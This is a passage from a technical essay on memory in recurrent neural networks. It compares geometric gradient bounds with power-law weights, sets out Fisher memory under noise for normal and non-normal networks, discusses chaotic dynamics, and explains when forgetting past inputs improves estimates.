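$$|\beta_j| \le M K \rho^{\,j-1}$$

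This is the geometric ceiling on $G$ from the plain network, applied to the forecast. If the best forecast gives old inputs weights that fall as a power of the lag, the ceiling drops below those weights at long lags. The table compares weights of $j^{-1.5}$ with the ceiling for $MK = 1$.

| $j$ | Weight needed | Ceiling, $\rho = 0.9$ | Ceiling, $\rho = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
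| 100 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | $2 \times 10^{-46}$ | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | practically 0 | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ |

Any fixed $\rho$ below 1 fails beyond some lag. Raising $M$ or $K$ postpones the failure only a little, since extending the lag by 100 steps at $\rho = 0.9$ takes a 38,000-fold increase. Song derives a condition on $\rho$ from this. For weights of $j^{-1.5}$, a forecast error 100 times smaller requires $-\ln \rho$ to be about 10 times smaller, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the time constant must be about 10 times longer.

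A long-lasting influence is necessary but not sufficient for a usable memory, and Song's experiments illustrate both points. Song trained networks with a fixed $\rho$ on three targets. A simple network with separate decay rates left 0.0007 percent of the variance unexplained when the target decayed exponentially at the rate $\rho$, 1.1 percent when it followed a power law, and 4.5 percent when it decayed exponentially but more slowly than $\rho$ allows. Adding units did not reduce the 4.5 percent. When Song moved $\rho$ towards 1, this network kept improving, but a gated network stopped improving partway.

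The number of units is less of an obstacle if their decay rates can be chosen freely. Song proves that the smallest error in approximating power-law weights with $r$ linear units falls roughly as $e^{-c\sqrt{r}}$, where $c$ is a constant. A modest number of units with well-spread rates can therefore approximate a power law closely, as the earlier mixtures of rates suggested.

### Weighing influence against noise

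So far, the state has depended only on inputs. Orhan and Pitkow point out that noise also enters during training, through dropout and the random choice of training examples. If the network preserves old noise as well as old inputs, a large $G$ may be little evidence of a usable memory.

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, introduced a measure that takes this into account, the Fisher memory curve. They studied linear networks that receive one number per step, with fresh noise in every unit:

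$$h_t = U h_{t-1} + w x_t + z_t$$

Here $w$ is the vector of input weights, with length one, and each entry of $z_t$ is independent noise with variance 1. A unit change in the input $k$ steps ago moves the current state by $U^k w$, whose length is $G$ at lag $k$. Meanwhile the noise from all past steps has accumulated into a cloud with covariance $\Sigma = \sum_j U^j (U^j)^\top$. The Fisher memory measures the squared shift relative to the size of the cloud in the same direction:

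$$F(k) = (U^k w)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (U^k w)$$

If all the other inputs are known, the best estimate of the input from the state has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{F(k)}$. In a linear network $F$ does not depend on the inputs, so it reflects only the architecture (*Memory of recurrent networks*, 2023). The noise in the state has a variance of at least 1 in every direction, so $F(k)$ can't exceed $G^2$. In this model, then, a tiny $G$ rules out a good memory, though a large $G$ does not guarantee one.

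For a single unit with recurrent weight $\lambda$, the accumulated noise has variance $1/(1-\lambda^2)$, so $F(k) = \lambda^{2k}(1-\lambda^2)$.

| $\lambda$ | $G$, lag 10 | $F$, lag 10 | $G$, lag 50 | $F$, lag 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.000005 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.61 | 0.0073 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.0020 | 0.95 | 0.0018 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases $G$ at lag 50 by more than half but reduces the information $F$ to a quarter of its value. $F$ sums to 1 over all lags for every $\lambda$, so slower decay only spreads the same total over more inputs.

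Ganguli and colleagues proved that this total is 1 for every network with a normal recurrent matrix, including every orthogonal one, regardless of the number of units. For any network of $N$ units, the total is at most $N$. If the units saturate, it is at most $\sqrt{N}$, which is 10 for 100 units.

Noise doesn't decay in an exactly orthogonal network, so it keeps accumulating and the original formula doesn't apply. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (Lee, 2026) handles this case by stopping after $n$ steps. The accumulated noise then has variance $n$ in every direction, which gives $F(k) = 1/n$ at every lag. After 1,000 steps, $G$ is still 1 for the first input, but an estimate of that input from the state has a standard error about 32 times the standard deviation of the noise added in one step.

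A non-normal network can do better by amplifying the signal before most of the noise enters. In a delay line of 100 units with connections of weight 1, $F(k) = 1/(k+1)$, and the total is 5.2. Raising the weights to 1.05 increases the total to 12, because noise that enters further down the line misses the earlier amplification. But the input must enter at the right place. Lee shows that the total, averaged over all directions of $w$, is 1 in every linear network. In the most strongly non-normal networks Lee tested, with 32 units, the total was typically 7.7 for the best direction and 0.0008 for the worst.

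Orhan and Pitkow found the same ranking when they used a linear readout to reconstruct old inputs from a state of 100 units. Without noise, a linear network allowed perfect reconstruction of the first input after 100 steps. With noise, a delay line allowed better reconstruction than an orthogonal network. The delay line was also better when they removed the noise and added the ELU nonlinearity, because an orthogonal network mixes inputs from different steps and the nonlinearity then makes them hard to separate.

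These results assume noise that is independent from step to step. According to *How noise affects memory in linear recurrent networks* (2024), memory loss depends only on how the noise's power is distributed over slow and fast fluctuations. For some distributions, including power laws, even strong noise causes no loss.

A fixed readout can also fail to use a memory that survives intact. Lee let networks keep transforming their stored state after the inputs and noise had stopped. The information stayed the same, but the accuracy of a readout trained for one delay fell to chance at others. Correcting the readout for the known transformation restored its accuracy. The rotating network from the start of this section has the same problem, since a number stored in the first unit moves to the second unit one step later.

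### Large gradients in chaotic networks

The largest values of $G$ come from chaotic networks, where tiny differences between states grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent measures this growth. It is the average change per step in the logarithm of a tiny difference between the states of two copies of the network that receive the same inputs, and a positive exponent means chaos. A network has as many exponents as units, one for each direction of growth or decay. According to *Fading memory as inductive bias in residual recurrent networks* (2023), this analysis is difficult for most networks that receive inputs.

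If differences grow by 10 percent per step, $G$ reaches about $10^{16}$ after about 390 steps, so the state is very sensitive to an early input. It is equally sensitive to rounding errors from the same step, and an error of $10^{-16}$ will have grown as large as the state itself. To recover the input, we would need to know every later error with the same precision.

Short-lived growth of small differences can help memory, though. *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias, 2016) analysed large random networks whose units receive fluctuating inputs. Without inputs, such a network becomes chaotic when its coupling strength exceeds 1. In one example, inputs raised this threshold to 1.48. Between the onset of local growth and the onset of chaos, small differences can grow for a while but always die out eventually. The capacity to reconstruct past inputs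 with a linear readout was highest in that range. *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos* (2019) found that three measures of short-term memory also peaked in discrete-time networks when the dynamics were stable with inputs but unstable without them.

### When forgetting helps

A network that loses its dependence on its starting state gives the same response to the same inputs every time. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes this as potentially desirable when a network must reliably produce a particular output for each input pattern. The wave-based network of Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues can both keep and lose the influence of earlier states, since its designer can set some gradient modes to persist and others to fade at a chosen rate.

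Forgetting old inputs also leaves more memory for recent ones. In a normal linear network with a total Fisher memory of 1, a unit with $\lambda = 0.9$ uses 88 percent of that total for the last ten inputs, while a unit with $\lambda = 0.999$ uses 2 percent. The slower unit is therefore worse if only recent inputs matter. *Homeostatic control of synaptic rewiring in recurrent networks* similarly argues that an organism in a changing environment may benefit from forgetting what was unimportant or did not last. In its model of the brain, repeated stimuli refresh their own memories, while other memories decay.

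Old inputs can make an estimate worse when the quantity being estimated changes. Suppose a network must report the current value of a quantity that drifts at random by about 0.1 per step, and it receives only measurements with an error of about 1. Averaging the last 1,000 measurements equally gives a typical error of 1.8, because most of them describe values that have since changed. Using only the latest measurement gives an error of 1. The best linear rule keeps 90.5 percent of the old estimate at each step and takes 9.5 percent from the new measurement, which reduces the error to 0.31. Under this rule, each measurement's contribution to the estimate falls by 9.5 percent per step.
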